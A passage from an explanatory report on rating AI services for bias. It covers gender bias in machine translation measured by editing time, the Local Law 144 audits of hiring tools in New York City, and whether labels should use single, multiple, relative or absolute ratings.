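| Professionals, Italian, clear gender | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 / 83 |
| Professionals, Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 / 58 |
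| Professionals, Italian, biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 / 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish, biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 / 93 |
| Professionals, German, biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 / 40 |
| Students, Italian, biographies | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about three times as much editing. The students were faster than the professionals because they mostly corrected gender and left other problems alone. Their results therefore measure more directly how much time and editing gender errors add.

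The measured time gap is probably somewhat larger than the real one. Savoldi and colleagues counted an unedited sentence as taking no time, but a user still has to read it to know it is correct. In the Italian biographies, professionals left 180 masculine sentences unedited and only 7 feminine ones. If each took five seconds to check, the feminine versions would take 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones, instead of 2.8. Every sentence also referred to a person, so the gap would be smaller in a typical manual or contract.

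Much of the extra work is not reflected in the price. Under one common scheme, where the rate rises with the amount of editing, the professionals' Italian work would cost about €203 for the feminine version of an average set and €177 for the masculine one. The feminine version would cost 14% more, although it took 78% more recorded time. Under a flat rate per word, both versions would cost €177, and the translator would not be paid for the extra time.

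The researchers then checked whether automatic measures of gender bias could predict these differences in time and editing. One measure scores the machine's output against a feminine and a masculine reference translation, using a standard metric called BLEU, and takes the difference between the two scores. It correlated only weakly with the differences in time and editing. A label based on this measure could therefore give a better rating to a translation system that creates more work for women who use it. The study tested only Google Translate, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

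A buyer would understand extra editing minutes per 1,000 words more easily than a BLEU difference. In the Italian biographies, correcting 1,000 words took roughly 37 minutes for the feminine version and 13 for the masculine one. But a tester would have to pay people to edit translations every time the service changed.

### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main example of a law that requires published measurements of AI bias. Employers that use a covered hiring tool must have had it independently audited within the past year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates about the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

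The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In this invented example, a tool screens 400 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40/42 = 0.95 |
| White women | 100 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30/42 = 0.71 |
| Black women | 100 | 42 | 1.00 |

The tool selects 35% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.83. It selects 36% of Black applicants and 41% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.88. Both ratios are above 0.8, the threshold in a common rule of thumb in US employment law. The low rate for Black men appears only when the results are broken down by race and sex together. Their ratio is 0.71, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 1.04. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.71 and keep using the tool.

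Under Local Law 144, the auditor normally counts what happened to real applicants, and uses test data when there are too few records. An auditor with black-box access instead chooses the inputs and can resubmit a CV under another name. The Local Law 144 audit covers the complete product in actual use, which audits of general language models can't do, but it doesn't separate the tool's behaviour from differences between the applicants. The auditor also depends on the employer or the tool's provider for records and payment, so the audit isn't third-party in Cen and Alur's sense.

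Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders can't see which tools they use. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide the law didn't apply to them.

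The New York State Comptroller also criticized enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

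This record strengthens the case for third-party ratings, because a tester who needs no permission can publish bad results. But a third party can't easily query hiring tools that only employers can access. For those tools, a legal duty to provide access may matter more than the label's design.

### One grade or several

A single grade is quick to read, but someone has to decide how much weight each measure gets. In the share-price study, the classical statistical model ARIMA had the least bias between companies and industries, with an average weighted rejection score of 3.96. Chronos, a model built for forecasting, had the smallest errors. Google's Gemini, given charts as well as numbers, was the least affected by faulty data. Which model is best overall depends on how much each of these matters to the buyer. The text-only version of Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, was worst on the measures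 of bias and robustness, so a buyer who cares about those could rule it out without choosing any weights.

Separate measures suit buyers with different needs. A company that translates repair manuals may hardly care about gender bias, while one that translates biographies may care about it most. Too many measures would overwhelm both. A sensible compromise is to publish a few ratings and let buyers set a minimum for each, then compare the remaining services on price or accuracy. None of these studies tested whether buyers choose better with that format than with a single grade.

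A relative rating ranks services against each other, while an absolute rating compares each service with a fixed limit. Suppose three translators render 1%, 2% and 3% of references to women as references to men, and another three do so for 30%, 40% and 50%. A relative rating gives both groups the ranks 1, 2 and 3. Those ranks are enough for a startup that has to buy one of the three, but the startup can't tell from them whether it should also hire someone to check the output. With an absolute limit of 5%, the first group passes and the second fails.

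Absolute ratings need a defensible limit, and services close to it will sometimes get the wrong verdict by chance. Publishing the percentage and its uncertainty next to the verdict reduces this problem, because buyers can apply a stricter or looser limit. It also shows progress over time, since the percentages would fall if every translator halved its errors, even though the ranks would stay the same.
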